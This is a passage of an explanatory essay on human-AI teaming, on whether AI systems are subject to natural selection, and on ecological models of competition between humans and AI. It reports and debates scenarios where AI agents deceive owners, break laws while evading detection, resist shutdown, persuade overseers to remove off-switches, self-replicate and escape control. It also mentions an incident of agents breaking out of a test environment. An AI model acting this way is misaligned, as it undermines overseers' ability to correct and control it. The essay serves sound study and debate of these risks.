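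All the finalists had engines and no engine entered alone, so these draws show only that the differences between the humans stopped mattering, not that the humans made their engines worse. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen goes further. He writes that the human's main job in a centaur team was to choose between programs when they disagreed, and that another program now does this. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, gives a more hopeful account, in which the human may become useful elsewhere in the system when a machine takes over one contribution. It includes the caveat that a contribution which helps at one stage can do harm at a later one.

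The essay *Cyborg periods* describes a stage between human and machine dominance when teams of humans and machines outperform either alone. In chess, these teams still had a small lead 17 years after Kasparov's defeat. The essay puts programming, trading and visual art in this stage, and allows that some fields may never leave it while others may pass through quickly. Chess may also be an unusually hard field for humans to stay useful in, because its rules and goal never change, whereas a business has to decide what to aim for and its customers may change their minds.

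### Experiments with humans, AI and both together

For other kinds of work, the most useful experiments measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, the combinations beat humans working alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two working alone, human or AI, by 0.23.

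The result depended on which partner was stronger. When the human alone was better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong moments. If that is right, human help starts to make results worse at about the point where AI overtakes the human, which is when advocates of merging most want merging to work.

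This result calls for caution. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the AI systems were simple classifiers from before today's language models. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a human made the final decision, which is only one way to divide the work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* adds that most of the experiments never told participants whether they had been right, so they could not learn when to rely on the AI. Its reanalysis found better results where people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, though it calls for experiments that test this directly.

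In newer experiments, combinations of people and AI still do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The combinations beat humans alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell short of the better partner by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this finding is exploratory. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so the newest models are probably missing.

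Some recent studies do find gains from combining people with AI. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with the help of a standard planning algorithm and a language model. The full team averaged 0.534, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the arrangements that left out the human or the language model. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition in which the best entries used AI for routine coding and exploration while people chose the approach and interpreted the results. By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that averaging the best human's forecasts of how new ventures would do with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the model alone. The people and the model never worked together, so the result is little evidence about real collaboration.

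A competitive market would be harder on humans than these experiments are. Most of them measure the quality of the work but leave out the person's pay, and many leave out the time the work takes. A human-AI team that only matched the AI alone would lose once a company counted those costs. Even the 10 per cent gain in the inventory experiment might not cover the pay of the person who produced it, and a better model might reduce that gain. But a small gain can be worth a lot when the stakes are high, and a hospital or a bank might pay someone to prevent a single expensive mistake.

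### Could anything keep the human in?

People may want human judgement for its own sake. Kasparov recalls that after he lost to Deep Blue, some people feared chess would die, and others replied that we still hold footraces although cars are faster. He rejected the comparison because cars don't help people run, while chess programs do change how people play. But it is right about what spectators pay for, since many of them follow grandmasters whom a program on a phone could beat. Such a preference matters under open competition, because customers' tastes are part of any market. But players in ordinary chess may not consult an engine during the game, so this preference protects unmerged humans. Centaurs, the teams of humans and programs that had merged in the broad sense, never attracted a comparable audience. Customers for steel or electricity mostly don't care who planned its production.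 And a taste for human work keeps people employed only as long as the customers who have that taste can pay.

The law may also require a human. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation in some settings, where it makes sense to ask only whether a person with AI does better than a person alone. This reply depends entirely on rules that restrain competition. A country can demand that a doctor approve every prescription, and no pharmacy there gains by leaving the doctor out. Two countries at war have no such rule between them, and the side whose weapons wait for human approval may lose. Companies under strict laws can also lose business to companies abroad unless the rules cover imports. Even a well-enforced rule can leave the human with little to do. Someone who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds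 for each and will probably sign whatever the machine proposes.

The most promising reply is that humans could supply the goals while machines supply the speed. Setting a goal takes little time, so Amdahl's law would limit the speedup only slightly. If a person gives one hour of direction for every 10,000 hours of work, and machines do the rest 100 times faster, the whole system runs 99 times faster. A rival with no human would be only about 1 per cent faster. A person could communicate such goals at 10 bits a second or even more slowly. This reply holds up better under open competition than the other two, but only in the sense that companies would have little reason to remove the human. They would not have much reason to keep her either if the machines could choose profitable goals themselves.

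The person would also need to know whether the machines were pursuing her goals. Checking the work herself would bring back the delay, and spending one hour in 100 on it would cut the speedup to about 50 times again. She could ask other AI systems to check, as programmers are starting to do, but then she would depend on those systems being aligned with her. If they were, she could stay in charge with almost no delay, but otherwise she might give instructions for some time before noticing that the systems weren't following them.

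## Whether AI systems are subject to natural selection

A company that waits for a human to approve each step may lose customers to a company that doesn't. That is competition, but natural selection also requires the winners to leave successors that resemble them, so that whatever made them win becomes more common. The difference matters for the claim that many kinds of intelligence will compete for resources. If AI systems only compete, developers decide what the systems are like and customers choose among them, but if the systems also evolve by natural selection, their character may come to depend on which traits lead to more copies, whatever the developers intended.

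### Variation, heredity and reproduction

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. None of them is specific to genes or living things. Darwin thought selection could act on languages.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets all of these conditions. Models vary because companies train different ones and customers adapt the same model to different jobs with their own instructions, tools and extra training. Heredity occurs because developers reuse earlier work. They can start from an existing model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and change them a little. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses designs, data and methods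 that worked before. Hendrycks points out that selection needs only some similarity between one generation and the next, not exact copies. Models also reproduce at different rates, because customers adopt some widely and ignore others, and rival companies imitate the successful ones.

He gives web browsers as an example of a technology that already evolves in this way. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer because it was slow and unreliable. Microsoft issued its last version in 2022 and turned to a new browser, Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a competitor's product. The example also shows that meeting the conditions for natural selection establishes little on its own, because the evolution of browsers mostly gave people better browsers.

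The arithmetic of the mutant bacteria applies to AI agents too. Suppose that 1 per cent of the agents in use have a trait that makes them leave 5 per cent more copies per generation than the others. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so the two groups are equal in size after ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94, generations. After another 94 generations, about 99 per cent of the agents have the trait.

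How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. If companies replace their models every three months, 94 generations take more than 23 years, which gives customers and governments time to notice the change. If agents copy themselves once an hour, 94 generations take less than four days. Hendrycks thinks AI systems could eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

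The example leaves open what the trait is. It could be accuracy, or it could be a talent for flattery. Hendrycks supports his use of evolutionary theory with the Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, which describes how the average value of a trait changes. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the change from one generation to the next is

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is how strongly an individual shows the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. In the example, the trait's share rises from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent in the first generation. The equation applies to anything that leaves copies, but it doesn't supply the covariance. If selfish AI systems leave more copies than others, selfishness spreads, and if they leave fewer, it becomes rarer. So even if AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, it doesn't follow that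 AI systems will become selfish.

### From competition to selfish machines

Hendrycks needs two premises to reach that conclusion. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's control over it. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He illustrates the first with a story he calls hypothetical and far from certain.

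In the story, companies and governments first use AI for routine work and check the results carefully. After months without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so managers drop them. They also give AI agents broader tasks, because asking for another successful advertising campaign takes less effort than describing one in detail. An agent with a broad task may need a bank account, authority over other agents, or the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to hand over these powers fall behind.

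The agents differ in the limits their owners set. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable. It will therefore tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. For similar reasons, Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents that deceive people when deception helps, gather money and influence, and are hard to switch off. If one agent is easy to deactivate and another has become part of a company's daily operations, managers are more likely to deactivate the first, and the second lasts long enough to leave successors.

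Such agents would then weaken human control further, for example by persuading their overseers that an off-switch makes them less reliable. Once AI systems did most of the work of developing new ones, the original designers' intentions would matter less with each generation. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents would probably be selfish, even if some developers succeeded in building altruistic ones. But he thinks people could resist this process by limiting what agents may do and through cooperation between companies and countries.

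Altruism can also evolve in animals, when it benefits relatives or when the recipient is likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect humans from AI systems. An AI system's closest relatives are other AI systems, and if machines could do everything better than people, people would have few favours to return.

Hendrycks quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who said that there is no good track record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and later that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". These remarks give a reason why humans might lose control, but not why the machines would use their power selfishly. Hendrycks relies on natural selection to explain the selfishness.

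Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. Male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals are selfish in this sense, and so, often, is an AI system that automates a task and leaves a person without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument, also counts AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable ones. Selection very probably does favour selfish AI in this sense, because the definition is broad enough to cover many useful products. But a spreadsheet that puts bookkeepers out of work does not threaten to take over the world. The alarming conclusion requires systems that deceive their owners or resist being switched off, and owners have good reasons to get rid of those.

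Hendrycks also argues from the history of AI. The chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that its engineers could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a system learns its own internal rules from data, and gave up much of their ability to explain what their systems do. This is decent evidence that competition leads developers to accept less transparency for better performance. It isn't evidence that the systems became more selfish, though selfishness would be harder to detect in a system that nobody can inspect.

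### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen was unpersuaded. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, he complained that Hendrycks made a series of verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would use a formal model. He found this especially odd because Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent.

Cowen wanted a model to include two facts. The first is that people use and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant, so AI will evolve to please people, at least for a while. The second is that people can give AI systems incentives, as an employer does with a worker she can't watch all the time. Economists have worked out which contracts do this well. The right contract can make a worker who doesn't mind risk work as hard as the employer wants, while one who dislikes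 risk will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount. If AI systems shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them, so selection would work against shirking.

A simple model shows why his request was reasonable. Suppose agents that cheat their owners leave 5 per cent more copies per generation than honest ones, but an owner who catches a cheat deletes it before it leaves any. If *p* is a cheat's chance of being caught in each generation, cheats leave 1.05 × (1 − *p*) copies for every copy an honest agent leaves. Cheating spreads if *p* is below about 4.8 per cent and declines if *p* is higher. When owners catch 10 per cent of cheats per generation, the ratio of cheats to honest agents halves about every 12 generations. When they catch only 1 per cent, cheats grow from 1 per cent to half of the population in about 119 generations, 25 more than if nobody checked.

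Hendrycks gives no estimate of such quantities, so his argument shows that selfish AI could spread, not that it probably will. But Cowen's assumptions are less reassuring than they look. Hendrycks does discuss AI's tendency to please people, and he notes that a product can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. People who train a model by rewarding the answers they believe are right also reward the mistakes they share. And a contract works only if the worker wants something the employer can give or withhold, which may not be true of an AI system.

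The simple model also treats *p* as fixed, but some cheats would hide better than others. Owners would delete the easily caught ones and keep copying the rest, so the average chance of catching a cheat would fall over time.

### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a broader objection. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders allow some dogs to have more puppies than others. Many breeds have become gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. They say he uses a definition that includes breeding to show that AI systems will evolve, and then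 predicts selfishness, which is typical only of unguided selection.

They describe the difference using the idea of a *Darwinian space*, from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. Selection is a matter of degree, so he places evolving populations in an abstract space whose dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Typical Darwinian populations lie close together in one region, while others meet the minimal conditions but lie further away. Most computer viruses, for instance, spread at different rates but don't mutate.

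Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from the typical cases of natural selection. Organisms change mostly through small mutations, while engineers can redesign a large part of a system. Most organisms inherit their traits from one or two parents, while AI companies borrow ideas from one another, so AI lineages become tangled. The most important difference is that humans with foresight choose which systems to keep and partly understand what their changes will do. For example, OpenAI employees decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not arise from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing for survival.

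The point about tangled lineages is weaker than the others. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that bacteria often pass genes to unrelated bacteria, and this does not stop bacteria from evolving. Antibiotic resistance often spreads through such transfers. If companies copied one another's successful agents, a harmful trait that helped sell them could likewise reach many lineages at once.

The point about foresight is much stronger, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and admit that a domesticated system can be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI weapons that kill most effectively.

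They also admit that a market can produce results that none of its companies wanted, but they deny that competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, governments regulated it, and accidents ruined reputations. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict rules, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

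These examples are encouraging, but in aviation the customers bore much of the risk. A passenger who chooses a careless airline may die in a crash. A company that uses an AI agent to mislead other people's customers may simply make money, and then only the law or the company's conscience will stop it. Boudry and Friederich mention two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to foresee every way it could fail, and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. They reply to the second point that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes, although breeding sometimes produced unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

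An intelligent system could also work out what its human selectors want and hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so the argument assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. They add that deception would take many generations to evolve, and that developers would have to miss it in each one. This is a good reply to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing. But training might produce a slight tendency to mislead for some other reason, such as people's preference for pleasing answers, and selection could then strengthen it without anyone noticing.

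Boudry and Friederich concede that their reply holds only as long as humans control reproduction. Domestic animals that escape and breed on their own go feral. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect the systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. In that scenario, they agree with Hendrycks that the danger to human societies would be grave.

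### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), warned of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It was written by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, an AI researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution. They distinguish *breeder scenarios*, in which humans set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises in open environments without human control.

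This distinction is nearly the same as the one between domestic and feral AI, but Müller and colleagues are more worried about both sides. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they note that AI systems could inherit improvements their predecessors acquired during use. Animals can't do this, since a blacksmith's children are not born with his muscles. AI systems could also improve by design rather than wait for useful mutations. They therefore want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

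Boudry answered in a short commentary in the same journal and at greater length in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat and thinks people who worry about AI give it too little attention. But he thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is, since humans still control how AI systems reproduce.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend their warning partly by arguing that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a company tests an agent 10,000 times and sees no failure. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers use the agent a million times a day,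 that allows for up to 300 failures a day. Müller and colleagues add that more useful systems tend to be harder to control, so people who breed for usefulness may also breed for loss of control. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers without human help, which is one way a breeder scenario could become an ecosystem scenario.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals by their behaviour and appearance. That is true, but a dog breeder's mistake usually affects one litter. If a company releases a model with a hidden flaw, every copy has it, and they may all fail in the same situation.

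They also disagree about how much caution the evidence justifies. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should act before scientists are certain. Boudry objects that excessive caution can also kill people. He blames it for keeping countries on coal when nuclear power would have been safer, and for interrupting AstraZeneca vaccinations during the Covid pandemic. But he makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks. On the most urgent policy question, both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

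In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Readers raised the incident in comments on Boudry's essay, and one said that it blurred the line between domestic and feral AI. It does not settle whether AI systems are subject to natural selection. The agents acted without authorisation, and OpenAI lost control of their behaviour for a time. But the company still controlled their reproduction, because it decided which models to train next and which to withdraw. If companies responded by discarding models that behaved this way, they would be selecting against such behaviour.

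### Whether selection needs goals

Boudry also argues that AI systems do not really deceive anyone. Animals deceive to survive or reproduce. Even a moth that has no idea its wing patterns are misleading carries genes that spread because the deception works. He says a chatbot that misleads a user is different because its own future does not depend on the outcome. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems that face threats to their survival. Boudry thinks people also wrongly treat a chatbot's goals as if they were like an animal's. A chatbot has narrow, temporary goals that its users or developers give it, while an animal has lasting drives and an interest in staying alive.

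In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen gives a biological explanation for this difference. He argues that values exist because living things must constantly repair and feed themselves or die. Natural selection therefore gave them inner guides that warn them before they make a fatal mistake. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Language models do not have to maintain themselves this way. They exist to be useful to others, and their goals come from users' requests. Heylighen concludes that they have no drive to preserve themselves, dominate anyone or compete for resources.

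This describes ordinary chatbots fairly well. It applies less clearly to an agent with a long-term task such as increasing a company's profits, because an agent that is switched off can't increase them. Some researchers call the general idea *instrumental convergence*: almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to survive and gain resources. Heylighen rejects it because he thinks the real world presents too many possibilities for any system to calculate the best way to pursue a single goal. But a system doesn't need to find the best plan to predict that being switched off would interrupt its work. Heylighen also says that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. If so, they could also absorb ambition and the fear of death, which presumably appear often in that text.

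Natural selection does not require goals. A virus has none, and Boudry himself notes that it can still do plenty of harm. If a chatbot's misleading answers make more people use it, and its developer trains the next version to do the same, then misleading answers become more common even if neither version cares about the result. This can happen even if Drexler is right about what selection acts on, because misleading answers depend on the parameters and training procedures that he says developers select. Boudry and Heylighen have good reasons to think that today's systems don't scheme for their own benefit, but those reasons are much weaker evidence about which traits would spread once AI systems copied themselves without supervision.

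### Who controls the copying

The dispute is mainly about who decides which AI systems are copied, and what those people reward. Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich all accept that AI development can meet the biologist's conditions for natural selection. Both sides also agree that uncontrolled copying would be dangerous. They disagree about the present situation, in which people control the copying but compete with one another.

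In that situation, some harmful traits are more likely to spread than others. An owner will replace an agent that resists being switched off if she notices the problem in time, so Boudry's comparison with domestic animals fits this case well. It doesn't fit Hendrycks's example of an agent that breaks the law and tries only to avoid getting caught, because the owner may be delighted with an agent that makes her richer this way. Competition could make such agents common unless governments caught and punished enough of their owners. A world full of them would be unpleasant and possibly catastrophic, but the contest would still be between people, because the agents would serve their owners.

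Control can also be partial. House cats live with people, but most choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as incompletely domesticated. Likewise, a company might let its AI agents start more agents whenever they needed help, because waiting for a manager's approval would slow the work. The company could still shut them all down by closing one account, but it would no longer approve each new one. Competition could move many companies in this direction without any of them deciding to give up control.

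Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to say when this has gone too far. Their letter, which PNAS published eight days after the rejoinder to Boudry, proposes that regulators check five properties:

- whether a system can create copies of itself without human help;
- whether its instructions, memories or code pass to later versions;
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting its own instructions;
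- whether something rewards some variants over others;
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry, as dog breeders do. Agents would be unable to obtain computers on their own, and before release, developers would have to show that they could shut the agents down.

This clearly improves on general warnings, but most of the thresholds are yes-or-no rules without numbers. The fourth property is also too easy to meet, because Rana and Singh count success in the market as a form of selection, and almost every commercial product faces that. The first property matters most. One way to measure it would be to adapt the reproduction number used for epidemics and count how many further copies an escaped agent makes, on average, before somebody deletes it. If that average is 0.9, then 1,000 escaped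 agents have about 350 descendants in the tenth generation, and the line dies out. If it is 1.1, they have about 2,600, and the population keeps growing until it runs out of resources or people find a better way to stop it.

The first AI agents to escape would probably leave fewer than one surviving copy each, on average. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, notes that domestication makes many organisms less able to thrive in the wild, although some succeed anyway. An escaped AI agent would need computers and electricity, which humans own and run. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, a review of Wooldridge's history of AI, goes further and says that computers could not evolve to replace humans unless they learned to replicate themselves completely without human help. That condition is too strict, because viruses evolve extremely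 fast even though they need the machinery of the cells they infect to replicate. An AI lineage could evolve similarly on computers that people built for other purposes.

Boudry is fairly optimistic about what would happen then. He points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that many viruses become milder over time, and he suggests that people could use domestic AI systems to hunt the feral ones. This might well work, especially if the domestic systems had far more computing power. The comparison with parasites is less comforting. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but escaped AI systems would be restrained in this way only as long as they needed people to run their power stations and factories.

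Boudry and Friederich also expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence grows, because very intelligent AI systems would plan their own development instead of leaving it to chance. That may be true of each system, but companies also plan their own development, and some still go bankrupt while others expand. If many AI lineages planned separately, those that planned to gather resources and make more copies would still become more common than those that planned to stay small. To escape selection, the lineages would have to agree on limits and enforce them, or one would have to control all the others.

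## Who wins when different kinds of agent compete for the same resources

AI lineages that gathered more and more resources would take some of them from others, and the argument attributed to Page predicts that the best would win. If "best" means the most intelligent, this is a prediction about competition for resources, which ecologists have studied for about a century. Their models describe populations that grow by using up resources, so they can apply to AI systems even if those systems do not evolve by natural selection. The models have terms for growth, losses and efficiency but none for intelligence, so in them intelligence matters only if it changes one of those three.

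### Competitive exclusion

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Gause reported growing three species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in glass tubes on a mixture of bacteria and yeast. Each species did well alone. When he grew them in pairs, *P. caudatum* died out beside *P. aurelia* but survived beside *P. bursaria*. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, this was because *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both ate mainly floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast.

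Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. They concluded that *P. caudatum* would have the advantage if the contest depended on using food quickly, and that *P. aurelia* would replace it if the contest depended on tolerating waste.

*Competitive exclusion* is the principle that two populations that depend on the same single limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely in a stable environment. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, shortened it to "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and illustrated it with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each depositor's savings. The depositor with the higher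 rate eventually owns everything.

If the two deposits start out equal, the faster-growing one needs about 47,000 years to reach 99 per cent of the money, and few environments stay the same for that long. Among AI agents that copied themselves every hour, the same advantage would give one kind a 99 per cent share in a little over five years.

The competitive exclusion principle does not identify the winner, so even if it is completely reliable, it does not support the claim that the cleverest competitor wins. For more than a decade, the biologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but which one sometimes varied even under the same conditions. Hardin quotes Darwin's admission that probably in no case could anyone say precisely why one species had beaten another. Hardin also concedes that nobody can test the principle on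 its own, because a believer who sees two species coexist will look for some hidden difference between them.

### How different competitors must be

The Lotka-Volterra equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s, show how different two competitors have to be to coexist. In the form that Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, use, they are

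d*N*₁/d*t* = *N*₁(*r*₁ − α₁₁*N*₁ − α₁₂*N*₂)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *N*₂(*r*₂ − α₂₁*N*₁ − α₂₂*N*₂)

where *N* is the size of a population and *r* is its growth rate per member when it has no competition. The α terms measure harm. For example, α₁₂ is the amount by which each member of population 2 slows the growth of population 1, and α₁₁ is the amount by which each member of population 1 slows the growth of its own population.

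Population 1, living alone, grows until it reaches *r*₁/α₁₁. A few members of population 2 can then establish themselves only if their growth rate, *r*₂ − α₂₁*r*₁/α₁₁, is positive. If each population can establish itself in this way while the other is at full size, neither can eliminate the other. Both conditions hold when

α₁₁/α₂₁ > *r*₁/*r*₂ > α₁₂/α₂₂

In words, each population must limit its own growth more than it limits its rival's, by enough to make up for any difference in their growth rates.

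For complete competitors all four α terms are equal, so coexistence would require *r*₁/*r*₂ to be both less than 1 and more than 1, which is impossible. If humans and an AI population overlap only partly, so that each harms the other half as much as it harms itself, they can coexist as long as the larger *r* is less than twice the smaller. If the AI population's *r* is 1.5 times the human one, humans survive at a third of the numbers they would have had alone. If it is three times the human one, they die out.

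In the classical model, when two equally matched species each harm the other more than themselves, the one that starts with more members wins, according to *Can a More Variable Species Win Interspecific Competition?* Such a contest would favour humans today, since they already hold nearly all the land, power stations and factories.

### Who wins when resources are scarce

The ecologist David Tilman found a way to predict the winner from traits that researchers can measure in advance. Every population loses members and needs a certain amount of its resource to replace them, which Tilman called *R*\* (R-star). As a population grows, it uses up the resource until only *R*\* is left. A rival that can live on less then keeps growing and pushes the resource below the level that the first population needs. *Competition between cyanobacteria and green algae at low versus elevated CO2* explains that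 when many species compete, they begin to decline one by one until only the species with the lowest *R*\* remains.

A common formula for growth per member is µ*R*/(*K* + *R*), where *R* is the amount of the resource available, µ is the maximum growth rate and *K* is the amount at which growth reaches half its maximum. Setting growth equal to the loss rate *m* and solving for *R* gives

*R*\* = *mK*/(µ − *m*)

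*Predicting the outcome of competition when fitness inequality is variable* uses the same formula in a model of an open tank, where the loss rate is the rate at which water flows through it.

Suppose two populations each lose a tenth of their members per unit of time, so *m* = 0.1. The fast grower has µ = 1.0 and *K* = 10, so it needs 0.1 × 10 / 0.9, or 1.11 units of the resource, to maintain its size. The slow grower has µ = 0.4 and *K* = 2, so it needs 0.1 × 2 / 0.3, or 0.67 units. When the slow population has reduced the resource to 0.67, the fast one grows at a rate of only 0.0625 but loses members at a rate of 0.1, so it shrinks towards extinction.

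The fast grower can still win while resources are plentiful. With 20 units available, its net growth rate is 0.57 against the slow grower's 0.26, and it grows faster until the resource falls below 3.33 units. A harsher environment can also reverse the final result. If both populations lose members three times as fast, the fast grower needs 4.29 units to maintain its numbers and the slow grower needs 6, so the fast grower wins even when resources are scarce.

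Researchers have tested the rule mostly on plankton, the tiny organisms that drift in water, and in many of these experiments the species with the lowest *R*\* came to dominate. In *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, however, species with a lower *R*\* tended to gain ground, but *R*\* accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, and two species produced most of the pattern. When the nutrient supply was balanced, the species with the highest maximum growth rates did best. A species also rarely has every advantage. *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* found that populations with faster maximum growth tended to need more light, nitrogen and phosphorus to survive, although the trade-off was fairly weak.

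A rough calculation shows how the rule might apply to people and machines. A hectare of very good wheat land yields about eight tonnes of grain a year, enough to feed about 30 people. Solar panels on the same hectare might supply 100 kilowatts on average, enough to run about 140 AI chips at 700 watts each, ignoring cooling and storage. Nobody knows how many chips it would take to do everything a person can do. If one chip were enough, the machines would need about a fifth of the land that people need for food. If it took 100 chips, they would need about 20 times as much land. The number of chips needed will probably fall as chips and software improve, while people will still need about as much food.

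The comparison currently makes the machines look more competitive than they are. The formula for *R*\* works only if a population's maximum growth rate, µ, is greater than its loss rate, *m*. Otherwise the population dies out however much of the resource it has. Chips wear out, and AI systems can't yet mine the materials, run the factories and build the power stations needed to make replacements. Without people, their µ is below their *m*, so they would die out even with unlimited sunlight.

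This dependence also bears on whether AI is a competitor. In *AI vs. Humans as Processors in an Environment*, a discussion on a physics forum, BillTre argued that people and AI data centres already compete wherever they draw on the same limited water and power. Another member replied that AI is a tool, so only the people who use it can compete. BillTre is right in the ecologist's sense of competition, in which trees compete for light without wanting anything. But people currently decide the result, as the reply implies. A town that runs short of water can refuse to supply the data centre, and nothing in the data centre will resist.

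### How other species fared against humans

The nearest thing to a test of Page's prediction is what happened to other species when humans spread. According to a 2004 review by the palaeobiologist Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, Australia lost about 88 per cent of its genera of large mammals, South America 83 per cent and North America 72 per cent, broadly in the period when people arrived. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost about 18 per cent. Scientists still dispute how much of this was due to changes in climate. Humans are more clearly responsible for the loss of the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, which vanished within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival, while the climate was changing little.

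Small creatures did much better. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth*, a 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, estimated that humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon and bacteria about 70 billion. A later estimate put ants at about 0.012 billion tonnes, more than all wild birds and wild mammals together. Most ants and bacteria live on things that people don't want, in places that people don't use. When people try to get rid of a microbe, they usually fail. They have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle plague rinderpest, and many bacteria have become resistant to drugs that used to kill them.

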